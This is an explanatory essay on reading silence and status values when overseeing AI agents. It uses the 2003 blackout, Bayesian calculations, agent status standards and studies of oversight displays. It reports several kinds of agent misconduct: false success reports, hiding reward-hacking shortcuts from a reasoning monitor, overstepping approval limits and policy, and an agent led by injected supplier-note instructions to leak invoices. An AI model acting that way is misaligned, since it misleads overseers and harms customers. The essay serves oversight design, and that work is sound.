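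Three minutes before the restart, the first major line had touched an overgrown tree and shut down. Two more lines hit trees and failed at 3:32 and 3:41, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Another major line failed just before 4:06. After that, the collapse would have been difficult or impossible to stop, according to NERC, which set operating rules for the North American grid.

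### How the operators read the quiet

Other people noticed the trouble before FirstEnergy's operators did. At 2:32 p.m., the neighboring company AEP called about a line that had switched off and on again five minutes earlier. The FirstEnergy operator had no alarm or log entry for it and dismissed the report as inaccurate or irrelevant. Field staff, a nuclear plant and two regional coordinators also called that afternoon. The callers were right, but their reports surprised the operators because they conflicted with what the operators believed about their own grid. The operators took the lack of alarms as evidence that the reports were wrong.

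The room had other signs of the failure. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading. The Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed the charts. The airline pilots who took minutes to notice that a guidance indication had disappeared also had trouble seeing that something was missing.

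One operator's log has an entry marked 2:14 about the loss of alarms, but the investigators could not tell whether the operator wrote it then or added it later. The support staff first heard about the alarm problem from the control room at 3:42, a minute after the third line failed.

FirstEnergy's alarm system could have been set up to report its own failure, but it was not. NERC counted this among the causes of the blackout, along with the lack of a procedure for informing operators, the incomplete test after the restart, and the lack of an overview display such as a live map of the grid. Automatic detection could have exposed the problem soon after 2:14, about 50 minutes before the first line failed. A full test after the restart could have exposed it at 3:08, after the first line had failed but 24 minutes before the second did.

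The Task Force recommended training operators and support staff to recognize abnormal behavior in their automation, and having independent experts test control systems every year. An earlier warning might have prevented the blackout. In the investigators' model, cutting power to some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41 would have saved the line whose loss set off the wider collapse. Nobody can know whether the operators would have done this if they had been warned. FirstEnergy could also have prevented the first three failures by trimming its trees.

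### What silence is worth

Silence from a monitor is evidence, and Bayes' rule, which shows how to revise a probability in light of new evidence, gives its value. Let *p* be the chance of a fault before anyone consults the monitor, *d* the share of faults it catches, and *a* the share of fault-free cases in which it raises a false alarm. A working monitor is silent either because it missed a fault, with probability *p(1 − d)*, or because there was no fault and no false alarm, with probability *(1 − p)(1 − a)*. The chance of a fault after silence is therefore

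*p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − a)]*.

Suppose 5% of an agent's tasks contain a fault, and a monitor catches 80% of faulty tasks and raises false alarms on 2% of sound ones. In 1,000 tasks, it misses 10 of the 50 faulty tasks and correctly raises no alert on 931 of the 950 sound ones. Of the 941 tasks with no alert, 10 contain a fault, or about 1.1%.

If the monitor works only a share *w* of the time, *wd* replaces *d* and *wa* replaces *a*.

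| Monitor | Silent, with a fault | Silent, no fault | Chance of a fault after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always working | 10 | 931 | 1.1% |
| Dead half the time | 30 | 940.5 | 3.1% |
| Never fires | 50 | 950 | 5% |

The overseer sees the same blank screen in all three rows. In the last row, the overseer can't learn anything about what the agent did from the blank screen, because it would have been blank whatever the agent did.

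The formula also shows that the shop would gain more from keeping the half-dead monitor running than from improving its detector. If the monitor were still off half the time, even a detector that caught 99% of faults would leave a 2.6% chance of a fault when there was no alert. Keeping the old detector but making sure the monitor was always on would lower that chance to 1.1%.

Repeated silence can also add little evidence that nothing is wrong. If a working monitor examines the same task ten times and its misses are independent, ten silences make a fault extremely unlikely. But if there is an even chance that the monitor was dead throughout, the chance of a fault only falls from 3.1% after one silence to 2.8% after ten. A manager who has seen no alerts for a month may therefore have no evidence from that month, because the monitor may have been dead the whole time.

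A similar calculation helps explain the dismissed phone call. Suppose a call like AEP's is ten times as likely when a line has failed as when it has not. Starting from 5%, the call alone raises the chance of a fault to about 34%. An operator who believes the alarm system is working, and also takes its silence into account, will put the chance at about 10%. The operator may therefore have reasoned soundly from a false belief that the alarms were working. The numbers are illustrative, and someone responsible for a power grid should arguably follow up on even a 10% chance.

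The operators could have questioned that belief, because their alarm system usually produced frequent alarms. NERC notes that on a typical day, scores of routine alarms would have printed during the 90 minutes or so before anyone became suspicious. If that means 40 alarms, arriving at random but at a steady average rate, a working system would stay silent for a given 20 minutes about once in 7,000 times. An operator who began with a 1-in-1,000 suspicion that the system was dead should have been about 88% sure of it by 2:34, half an hour before the first line was lost. Real alarms tend to come in bursts, which weakens the inference, but FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed before, so 1 in 1,000 may have been too low a starting estimate.

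### Four causes of the same silence

Silence from an AI agent or its monitor could mean there was nothing to report. It could also mean that nobody checked, that the check broke down or missed the problem, or that the result did not reach the overseer.

| What the shop's manager sees | Nothing there | Not checked | Check failed | Result withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A search for complaints returns nothing | No customer complained | The agent searched only this week's messages | The search timed out and returned an empty list | A privacy filter removed the matches |
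| "No issues found" in the day's refunds | The refunds are correct | The agent opened only some of the records | The agent compared the wrong columns | The agent saw a mismatch and left it out |
| The run ends without a status | There were no returns to process | The agent stopped before its final check | The agent crashed halfway through a refund | The agent wrote a status, but the screen dropped it |
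| The monitor raises no flag | Every action was acceptable | The action took a route the monitor does not cover | The monitor stalled | The monitor sent its alert to a mailbox nobody reads |

All three unwelcome causes were present on the afternoon of the blackout. The regional coordinator did not include the first line that failed among the key locations it monitored, so that part of the grid went largely unchecked. FirstEnergy's alarm program had failed. The support staff knew that the servers were down but did not tell the operators.

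Finding out which cause applies usually means asking a different question. If a search for complaints comes back empty, the manager can search for a complaint that is known to exist. Finding it shows that the search works, at least for messages of that kind. The agent's software can also report how many messages it searched. Unlike "0 matches" alone, "0 matches in 412 messages" rules out an empty folder and a search that never ran.

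To interpret "No issues found," an overseer needs a record of what the agent examined and some idea of how well it finds faults. In one test, agents that opened every file still missed nearly a third of the planted defects, so the record alone is not enough. If a run ends without a status, someone should check the end state before restarting it. If the agent crashed after sending the $120 refund but before recording it, a second run could pay the customer twice.

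A missing flag is the hardest signal to investigate because there may be thousands a day. The shop can estimate how many faults get past the monitor by checking a random sample of unflagged actions. Checking only the flagged actions can show how many alarms are false, but it cannot reveal missed faults.

### An agent that never reported failure

An overseer may assume that the agent itself would report any failure. This assumption proved unreliable in a small experiment that a developer described on an online forum. The developer gave a browser agent four tasks: logging in to a website, counting items, operating controls that changed, and deleting items until one was left. Two models, Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b, each attempted every task 20 times, for a total of 160 runs. A separate program checked the final state of the page against a preset condition that the agent never saw.

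The agent succeeded in 64 runs, falsely reported success in 91, and reached the step limit without a conclusion in the other five. It never reported failure, so the absence of a failure report was no evidence of success in these runs, just as the absence of an alert is no evidence of safety when the monitor never fires.

The agent was able to report failure. In a separate test, the developer cleared the site's cookies and reloaded the page halfway through the login, which sent the agent back to the login page. Mistral Small then reported the failure in 18 of 20 runs. Agents may mention an obvious interruption but not a wrong count, which looks much like a right one.

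A single detection rate can hide a serious gap if a monitor catches some types of failure more reliably than others. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures, including every interrupted session but no miscounts, and miscounts affect 1% of tasks. If there is no alert, the session was not interrupted, but the chance of a miscount is still about 1%. An overseer who knows only the 80% figure would wrongly think that the lack of an alert made both less likely.

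The results are weak evidence about agents in general. The developer wrote the testing program, ran it and checked the results alone, and nobody else had repeated the work. The developer also found five measurement errors in the program, and others may remain. Neither model was close to the leading ones of late 2026. The total of 91 false reports also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Both models logged in correctly every time but almost always failed at counting and at the changing controls. The models also differed in the deletion task, where Mistral Small falsely reported success 12 times and gpt-oss-120b twice.

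The rate of false successes may be unstable even for one model and one task. In earlier sessions with a third model, Llama-3.3-70B, the share of logins that ended in a false success ranged from 10% to 60%, although the instructions were the same. The model would log in, click "Logout", and then report success. The hosting company has since withdrawn the model, so the developer cannot extend those tests.

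### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

When a monitor reads a model's written reasoning, training can reduce its alerts without improving the model's behavior. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case involving reward hacks, which are shortcuts that earn a model a high score without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026) quotes the key figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

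In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts in the reasoning dropped by 61% during training, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the 26% rise, 126 over the same number of tasks at the end. It would have left about 11 unmentioned at the start and 46 at the end. A monitor that flagged every mention would have raised 89 flags at the start and 80 at the end, which would have looked like a slight improvement even though the number of missed shortcuts had quadrupled. The 61% drop would have looked like an even larger improvement. Perhaps the model still mentioned most of its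 shortcuts but in fewer words.

The penalty was probably the cause, because in a comparable run where the grader could not see the model's reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts at roughly the same rate throughout training. However, this compares only two runs, and the figures might differ for a larger model or a stronger penalty. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the result as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

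Google could see the problem because its researchers looked at the solutions as well as the reasoning. An overseer with only the reasoning monitor would have seen fewer warnings and could easily have concluded that the model was improving. A drop in alerts is as ambiguous as silence, since there may be fewer faults or the monitor may have become worse at catching them. The shop faces a milder version of this problem if it rewards an agent for having few flagged refunds.

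### The case for quiet displays

A quiet display shows little or nothing while conditions are normal, which leaves the overseer's attention free for faults. If 50 agents instead reported once a minute that they were working normally, their overseer would receive 3,000 messages an hour and could easily miss a real warning. The Task Force similarly argues for alarms because nobody can watch and understand everything on a power grid at once. The crew at Three Mile Island had more than 100 alarms going off and would have been better served by fewer.

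But a quiet display also removes a source of evidence. FirstEnergy's routine alarms distracted operators on ordinary days, but their absence was the best clue that the alarm system had failed. If the company had suppressed them, the operators would have had even less chance of noticing. A designer who removes routine messages therefore needs to provide another sign that the system is still running.

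One replacement is a self-test, which introduces a known fault and checks that the system raises an alert. In the shop, the software could regularly send the monitor a fake refund to the wrong customer, without contacting the payment provider. The test has to cover the whole path from fault to alert, which FirstEnergy's diagnostics did not.

Between self-tests, the monitor can send a regular signal, often called a heartbeat, to a separate program that alerts someone if the signal stops. The monitor should send it only after completing a check, because otherwise a stalled monitor could keep sending it. The receiving program should not depend on the monitor's software, since FirstEnergy's backup server took over the stalled program and then failed too. The alert also has to reach the people who take silence to mean that nothing is wrong, but FirstEnergy's automatic pages went only to the support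 staff.

The third requirement is that the display show when the last check was completed. "No alerts, last checked 2:14 p.m." would have looked increasingly out of date as the afternoon went on. This time has to come from the check itself, because a screen's clock can keep running after the data has stopped, as FirstEnergy's paper charts did. Overseers may not read the time, so the display should also change its message once the last check is too old, for instance from "No alerts" to "Not monitoring".

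How often to test depends on how often the monitor fails. Suppose it fails without warning once every 1,000 hours of operation on average, and nobody notices until the next test. With daily tests, it will be down about 1% of the time, and the chance of a fault when there is no alert will be about 1.1%, roughly what it would be if the monitor were known to be working. With yearly tests, it will be down about 89% of the time, and that chance will be 4.6%, barely better than with no monitor. The yearly inspections that the Task Force recommended can show that a control system is able to raise alarms, but they could not have caught a program that stalled at 2:14 p.m. on a Thursday.

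Health checks have drawbacks. They can raise false alarms, as with the rule that ended more than a fifth of runs because agents had omitted a progress marker. Test alerts can also teach people to ignore real ones, so it is better for software to confirm most of them and show people only the failures. The program that listens for the heartbeat can fail too, and so can any program added to watch it. The last-checked time still gives the overseer some evidence that does not depend on an alert arriving.

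Even when the monitor works perfectly, relying on a quiet display is only a light check, so it suits only work where faults are rare and a missed one does little harm. The 1.1% figure, for example, depends on a starting fault rate of 5%. In the long file reviews described earlier, agents left at least one file unopened about 68% of the time. If the same monitor watched for this and stayed silent, there would still be about a 30% chance that the review was incomplete, and the overseer would do better to ask for the list of files the agent had opened.

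## What should a status value say?

Designers can make any status value as informative as a list of the files an agent opened if they treat it as a claim that somebody makes, and record six parts of the claim:

- what it covers
- which state it asserts
- who observed that state
- what evidence the observer had
- when the observation took place
- what nobody checked

"Refund complete" identifies a refund and leaves out nearly everything else. The lamp at Three Mile Island left out which state it asserted.

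### The refund as a record

When the shop's agent refunds $120 for the returned coat, the shop's software could store a record instead of just "complete". The middle column below shows the record if the provider confirms the refund, and the right-hand column shows it if the connection drops before the provider replies.

| Part of the claim | Provider confirms | Connection drops |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | One $120 refund to the customer's card, for one coat | The same |
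| State asserted | The provider has accepted the refund | None: the refund may or may not exist |
| Observer | The shop's software | The shop's software |
| Evidence | The provider's own record, found by refund number | No reply to the request, and no reply to a later lookup |
| Time of observation | Monday, 2:05 p.m. | Monday, 2:05 p.m. |
| Not checked | Whether the money has arrived; whether the coat came back undamaged | Whether the provider received the request |

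The manager doesn't need all six parts at once. For the confirmed refund, a short label could be "Provider accepted refund, Monday 2:05 p.m. Arrival not checked." For the other refund, it could be "No answer from provider since Monday 2:05 p.m. Do not resend."

If the connection drops before the payment provider replies, the software can't tell whether the customer was paid, so neither "complete" nor "failed" is justified. Suppose a shop sends 1,000 refunds a month, each for $120, and the connection drops on 20 of them, half of which went through anyway. If the software marks all 20 "complete", ten customers don't get their money. If it marks them "failed" and the agent sends them again, ten customers get paid twice and the shop loses $1,200. If it marks them "unknown", somebody has to look up 20 refunds, which is probably the least harmful of the three outcomes. Many payment providers also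 let a shop attach a unique key to a request, so that repeating it cannot create a second refund.

### When every call works and the result is wrong

The record takes its evidence from the provider because an agent's calls can all succeed and still produce the wrong result. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) studied this in *One Success Isn't Reliability* with ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment. In each of its 507 tasks, an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows a written company policy, and changes records with software tools. The tasks cover online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. When a run ends, a program reads the records directly and compares them with the correct ones. In 30 tasks, the test also checks the agent's final message, for instance for a disclosure the policy requires.

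Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* reports results for 12 models that each attempted every task 20 times. Of the 121,680 runs, 79,853 failed. In 67% of these failures, the agent's final message signaled completion, the agent had used at least one tool that changes records, and its last call had returned no explicit error. Someone reading the log could easily have mistaken these runs for finished work. Even if every successful run also looked finished, 56% of the runs that looked finished had failed.

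That share would probably be lower for a leading model. The 12 models together passed only 34% of their runs, while Claude Opus 5, the best model in the paper, passed 66.5%. The tasks are also synthetic, and their policies contain more traps than a returns desk would normally face.

A check has to confirm that every required change happened, that each field holds the right value, and that the agent changed nothing else. In 25% of the failed runs, a required change never happened. In 78%, a field held the wrong value, and in 43%, the agent made a change that nobody had asked for. Many runs had more than one problem. A program that checked only whether a refund existed would miss a refund of the wrong amount, or a second one to a stranger.

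Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* describes an agent that told a hotel guest it had added a request for a quiet room. The booking's special requests field was still empty, so checking the booking would have exposed the error.

In another task, an employee asked for more access to an internal application. The attempt to grant it returned an error, but the agent told the employee that it had updated the access. The company's records contained "has_access=true", which was accurate but referred to read-only access the employee already had. A status of "has access" needs to state which access it covers.

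The third case is harder, because the records matched what the agent reported. A car insurance customer asked for more time to pay $210. The agent looked up her history and found two extensions in the past 12 months, the most the extension policy allowed. It granted a third, closed the support ticket, and told her so. Every call that changed a record succeeded, so checking the agent's report against the database would have confirmed it. Only a comparison with the policy revealed the failure. An accurate status would have been "Extension granted; eligibility not checked".

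The tests can also be stricter than the customer. One customer asked for an update on a ticket about a missing package, and the agent correctly told her it was still open. She replied that this solved her problem, but the run failed because company policy required the agent to put the ticket on hold. Whether the agent completed the task depends on whether the customer or the company defines it, so someone sometimes has to decide what the status covers before the work starts.

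An agent's past success is a poor substitute for checking the current run. Kimi-K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, passed 476 of the 507 tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but only 68 every time. On the other 408 that it passed at least once, it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed from the same starting point.

### What "completed" and "ok" mean in current standards

Many agents already report their status in standard vocabularies. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) sets rules for how one agent hands work to another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) sets rules for how an agent hands work to its tools, such as the program that contacts the payment provider. OpenTelemetry is a standard for recording what software does, and each "span" in the record describes one operation.

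| | Success value | What it guarantees | Who sets it | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Completed | The agent considers the task successfully finished | The agent that did the work | "Unspecified": unknown or indeterminate |
| MCP tasks | Completed | A result is available, possibly an error message | The server that runs the tool | None for unknown; tasks usually start as "working" |
| OpenTelemetry | Ok | A developer or operator has judged the operation successful | A developer or operator | "Unset": nobody has recorded a verdict |

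Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* defines nine task states for A2A. "Completed" means the task "has finished successfully", and the agent itself sends the update. In sample code from Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), the agent's program does its work, sends the output, and then sends "completed" with the message "Done!", without checking in between whether the output is right. The agent that delegated the work can't easily check either, because, according to A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, agents cooperate without access to each other's memory or tools.

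The "unspecified" state exists because the data format needs a state numbered zero, as Ghumare explains. Software reads that zero when the sender has filled in nothing, so "unspecified" may mean only that someone forgot the field, not that the outcome is unknown. An agent that tried and failed to find out whether a refund went through has no separate state to report that.

"Completed" means less in Model Context Protocol (MCP) than in A2A. Under MCP's *Tasks*, a task is "completed" even if the tool returned a result with the flag "isError: true". "Failed" is only for errors in the protocol itself, such as a malformed request. If the provider refuses the refund and the tool reports this properly, the task is "completed" and the refusal is inside the result.

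This reverses the rule in the previous version of the Model Context Protocol, whose documentation counted the same flagged result as "failed". *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension* (Vaswani, 2026) also implies this when it describes the new version's "clearer separation" of the two kinds of error. The separation is reasonable, because a programmer needs to know whether the messaging or the tool broke. But a dashboard that counts "failed" tasks could show fewer failures after the upgrade, even though the provider was refusing as many refunds as before.

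The error flag has a default too. In the 2025 versions of the MCP schema, a missing flag means no error. A tool whose programmer never thought about errors therefore looks the same as one that checked for errors and found none.

Other MCP terms can also be misread. A reply to a status query can contain both "resultType: complete", which describes the reply, and "status: working", which describes the task. The server also sends "complete" when it acknowledges a request to cancel, although it doesn't have to stop the work. A manager who sees that acknowledgement could wrongly conclude that the refund won't go out. A server may also mark a task "failed" after the task's storage period runs out, so "failed" doesn't prove that the customer wasn't paid.

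OpenTelemetry is the strictest of the three about success. Its *Tracing API* reserves "Ok" for operations that a developer or operator has "validated". It says general-purpose libraries should not set "Ok" by default and should leave the status "unset" unless there is an error. Most ordinary successes are therefore "unset", along with any failures the library didn't detect. An older OpenTelemetry list defined "OK" as "Not an error, returned on success", which is a much weaker claim.

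A span can also cover less than its name suggests. A span that records sending a message often ends before another program starts to process it. If the shop's software puts refunds in a queue, the "send refund" span could end without an error before the provider receives the request.

Suppose the provider refuses the $120 refund in an ordinary reply, and the agent overlooks the error flag. The MCP task is "completed", the OpenTelemetry span may be "unset", and the agent sends "completed" through A2A. Only the A2A status is false, but a manager who looked at all three would see no sign of the refusal.

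Translating between sets of status values can lose more information. Corti offers agents through two A2A interfaces, but only one shows the "rejected" and "authentication required" states. The other reports both as "failed", with a message giving the reason. Calling a rejected task "failed" does little harm, since both states are final. But "authentication required" only interrupts a task, which could continue once somebody logs in. Software that reads the status and ignores the message would stop the task unnecessarily.

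### Older answers to the missing value

The problem of blank values is much older than AI agents. In a medical record, an empty allergy field might mean that the patient has no allergies or that nobody asked, and a doctor who confuses the two could prescribe a dangerous drug. HL7, which sets standards for exchanging health records, therefore has codes for why a value is missing. Several of these codes could also be used for the refund.

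| Reason | In a health record | For the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Not asked | Nobody asked about allergies | Nobody queried the provider |
| Asked but unknown | The patient didn't know | The provider had no answer |
| Temporarily unknown | The laboratory is still working | The provider is still processing |
| Masked | Privacy rules hide the value | The provider hides the bank's reply |
| Not applicable | The question doesn't fit this patient | The customer exchanged the coat |

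The shop can resolve "not asked" by sending a query, but if the status is "asked but unknown", asking again may achieve nothing. The codes are useful only if they are chosen correctly, and a busy nurse or an agent could pick "unknown" every time because it is never entirely wrong.

Edgar Codd, who devised the relational model behind most business databases, made a similar distinction in the 1980s between data that is missing but applicable, such as an employee's unrecorded birth date, and data that is inapplicable, such as the sales commission of someone who doesn't sell. His scheme needed a logic with four truth values instead of two. SQL, the standard database language, kept a single blank value, "null", for both, which was simpler but can cause errors of its own.

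In SQL, comparing null with anything gives neither true nor false. Suppose the shop's database has 960 refunds marked "succeeded", 20 marked "failed" and 20 with a null status. A search for refunds whose status is "failed" returns 20, and a search for those whose status is *not* "failed" returns 960, because the 20 nulls match neither search. A manager who subtracts the 20 failures from 1,000 will count 980 successes. If the software stored the word "unknown" instead of null, the second search would return 980 refunds, including 20 that visibly need attention.

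Under North American railway operating rules, when a normally lit signal is dark, the train crew must treat it as showing its most restrictive indication, which for many signals is stop. A burned-out bulb can therefore delay a train but should not send it onto occupied track. The rule depends on crews knowing where to expect a signal.

The railway rule also depends on there being a safe choice. A stopped train is usually safe, but a refund with an unknown outcome has no equally obvious safe reading. If the shop treats it as unpaid, it may pay twice. The nearest equivalent to stopping the train is to look up the result before promising the customer anything or sending the refund again. Designers who want to copy the rule have to work out the restrictive action for each kind of task, and for some tasks, such as a half-finished change to a live website, waiting may also do harm.

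### Who observes, and who may write "verified"

The strongest argument for independent observation is that an agent's report can repeat the agent's mistake. In the customer-service tests described earlier, false successes were much rarer where the customer could check the system too. But the shop's software needs access to the provider's records, each refund needs a second query, and somebody has to define the right result. ThinkingBox can compare an entire database with the correct one because its designers worked out the answer in advance. A shop can't do this for every return, but it can check narrower facts, such as whether exactly one refund exists, whether the amount matches the receipt, and whether the money went to the original card.

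An easier option, which Microsoft recommends for agents in general, is for the agent to check the affected records before it reports success. This would catch an agent that had wrongly assumed a call worked. It would help less with an agent that misreports its work, since that agent could also misreport the check. Some claims have no outside record to check. For example, the agent's account may be the only explanation of why it chose to refund the customer instead of offering an exchange. Such claims belong in the record, with the agent named as the observer.

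The word "verified" needs tighter control than other status values because readers will stop checking when they see it. OpenTelemetry's restriction on "Ok" is a good start. A shop could go further by technically blocking the agent from marking its own refunds "verified", which is stronger than instructing it not to. A separate checking program can become a bottleneck, and refunds will pile up as "not checked" when it is down, but that status will be accurate.

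Restricting who sets the value isn't enough. A developer could follow the rule and still add a line that marks every run "Ok" when it reaches the end, without checking any result. OpenTelemetry also tells analysis tools to suppress errors they would otherwise report for an "Ok" operation. This hides harmless errors, but it would also hide real ones if a run were marked "Ok" carelessly.

### When an old reading should expire

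An observation can go out of date, so a status record should keep the time when the agent made it. A2A's timestamp gives the time when the status "was recorded", which may be later. If an agent looks up a refund at 2:05, works on other returns, and writes its status at 2:40, the timestamp makes the refund information look 35 minutes newer than it is.

How long a status reading should be treated as current depends on how quickly the state can change and how much work it takes to check again. Suppose 1% of accepted refunds are returned to the shop within 30 days. Checking 1,000 refunds every day for that period would take 30,000 lookups to find ten problems. The shop could rely on the provider's notices of returned money and look up each refund once at the end, which would take 1,000 lookups and catch any returns whose notices went missing, though some customers would wait longer for a correction.

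An expired status should change to "accepted Monday, not checked since", because age alone is not evidence of failure. If the software turned every expired status into a warning, about 99% of the warnings in this example would be false, and the manager would learn to ignore them.

Expiry is hard to reconcile with standards that treat success as final. A completed A2A task accepts no further messages, and under OpenTelemetry, software should ignore any attempt to change an "Ok" status. Finality helps programmers, who need to know when to stop waiting, and it causes trouble only if the final status can later become false. If the bank returns a refund on Thursday, "Refund complete" becomes false and can't be changed in these systems, while "The provider accepted the refund on Monday" is still true and the return can be recorded separately.

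### Are more values just more to misread?

The argument for a short vocabulary is that people and programs already misuse long ones. A2A has nine states, and at least one company shows only some of them on one of its interfaces. MCP has five, and the meaning of one changed within a year. A manager who confuses "complete" with "paid" might do no better with "accepted", "settled", "returned" and "unknown", and would have more words to learn. The ThinkingBox results are not evidence either way, because the tests measured agents and no human overseer read the statuses.

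It is reasonable to give two conditions separate names only if the reader would act differently on them. "Refused" and "no answer" need separate names because the manager should contact the customer about the first and look up the second. "Refused by the bank" and "refused by the card network" may not, if the shop would respond to both in the same way. The software can still store the finer distinction for whoever investigates later. By this standard, Corti loses little by merging "rejected" with "failed", but merging "authentication required" keeps the reader from taking an action that would have saved the task.

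The limit is also a reason not to add "unknown" in some places. If nobody will look up the unknown cases, the value only moves the ambiguity from the refund to a list that no one reads. A shop that adds it has to assign someone to clear the list.

People may also trust "verified" too much. On the Therac-25, for example, "verified" covered only the typed settings. It is safer to name the check, because a reader who sees "amount matches receipt" is more likely to wonder about the recipient than one who sees "verified". This matters most when the agent really made a change but wasn't allowed to. In one ThinkingBox task, a traveler wanted to switch a $1,450 hotel booking to a cheaper room, a change that required a manager's approval. The model Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts, refunded money, and marked the ticket solved. A program that checked only whether the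 booking had changed would have marked all 15 "verified".

Training can widen such gaps. When Microsoft rewarded the same model for passing ThinkingBox's checks on other tasks, the model went from passing 38 benchmark tasks in all 20 attempts to passing 107, and it stopped changing the hotel booking without approval. But Microsoft warns that such a reward covers only what the checks require. An agent trained on checks of the amount could become very reliable about amounts but no better about recipients, while its work was marked "verified" more often.

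A "verified" mark can do more good than harm even when reviewers overtrust it. Suppose reviewers catch a share *h* of faults when they look, and an automatic check catches a share *v*. In the worst case, reviewers who see "verified" stop looking entirely and only the check catches faults, so the mark does net harm only if *v* is smaller than *h*. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* corrected 39% of the hidden defects, so a check that caught half of such defects would have been an improvement even if every participant had stopped looking.

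The calculation's weak point is that it treats all faults as equal. A check of amounts might catch 90% of the shop's errors, nearly all of them worth a few dollars, while the manager had been catching the rare refund to a thief by reading the records. If the manager stopped reading them because they were marked "verified", the shop would have fewer errors but could still lose more money.

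## Which displays reduce misreadings?

A manager who sees "verified" may stop checking, and a column of green check marks could have the same effect. One of the few experiments on displays for overseeing AI agents tested a display with such marks. People caught no more of the agent's errors with this display than with the ordinary record of its work, and they felt more confident in the wrong answers they accepted.

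### Three studies of one agent's record

Magentic-UI is an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf and keeps a trace, a record of its steps with summaries and screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people check this trace, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

The first study used the trace as it was. Participants asked the agent, among other things, how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right total. Another participant, ordering a pizza, read that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held two. Participants found the trace long and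 repetitive.

For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. The Flowchart showed the agent's main steps as linked boxes. The Citation display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots. The Specification display listed the task's requirements, with a check mark beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, for example that a museum member would bring no guests.

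| Display | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 s |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart encourages this mistake because it shows a sensible plan and hides a badly executed step. But each display came with its own three tasks, so the Specification display may have had easier tasks. Participants also spent longer with that display and went back to the full trace more often, and the extra checking may have helped as much as the design.

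The third study was a fairer test. The researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the trace, highlighted the relevant parts of the screenshots, and compared this display with the ordinary trace. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with each display and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and averages that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

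| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Time to catch a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The small gain in correct judgments came entirely from cases where the answer was right. Participants had rejected two of these answers when they used the ordinary trace. They caught wrong answers about 40 seconds faster with the new display, but the 95% interval for this difference includes zero, so even the time saving is uncertain.

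The change in confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than a right one, and a colleague could have used that doubt as a reason to check again. With the new display, they were about equally sure in both cases. This comparison is based on only 11 wrongly accepted answers per display, and the interval for the rise in confidence runs from about zero to a very large effect.

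The check marks may have contributed. The researchers added them by hand but relied on the agent's own account, so when the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green check mark that looked like independent verification. A display that checked each requirement against the website might do better, but the study did not include one. Many participants also opened a browser and repeated the task themselves, which may have hidden an advantage of either display.

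*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites another comparison with a similar pattern, in which the method of overseeing computer-use agents affected how often people encountered problematic actions more than how well they corrected them.

### Showing what an action would complete

Sometimes a request looks harmless because the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, but the report contains the raw invoices, which the user said not to send.

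Their Cumulative Consent Ledger is an approval screen meant to expose such cases. Software outside the agent records each action and tracks where every file came from. If *L(x)* is the set of sources behind file *x*, a new file made after the agent has read *x₁* and *x₂* gets at least

*L(x₁) ∪ L(x₂)*,

which is every source behind either file. The rule is cautious, because it counts a source even if the agent copied nothing from it.

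When the agent asks to send the report, the ledger shows the user's original restriction word for word, along with the exact file and recipient. The combined effect appears just above the buttons: the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The reviewer can open the recorded events behind this statement. The screen does not label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction.

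Hossain and colleagues tested it with 80 unpaid volunteers recruited through social media and divided equally among four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, and half of the requests were unsafe. The log and the ledger contained the same facts.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
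| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Log, which adds the user's restriction and the history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger, which adds the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

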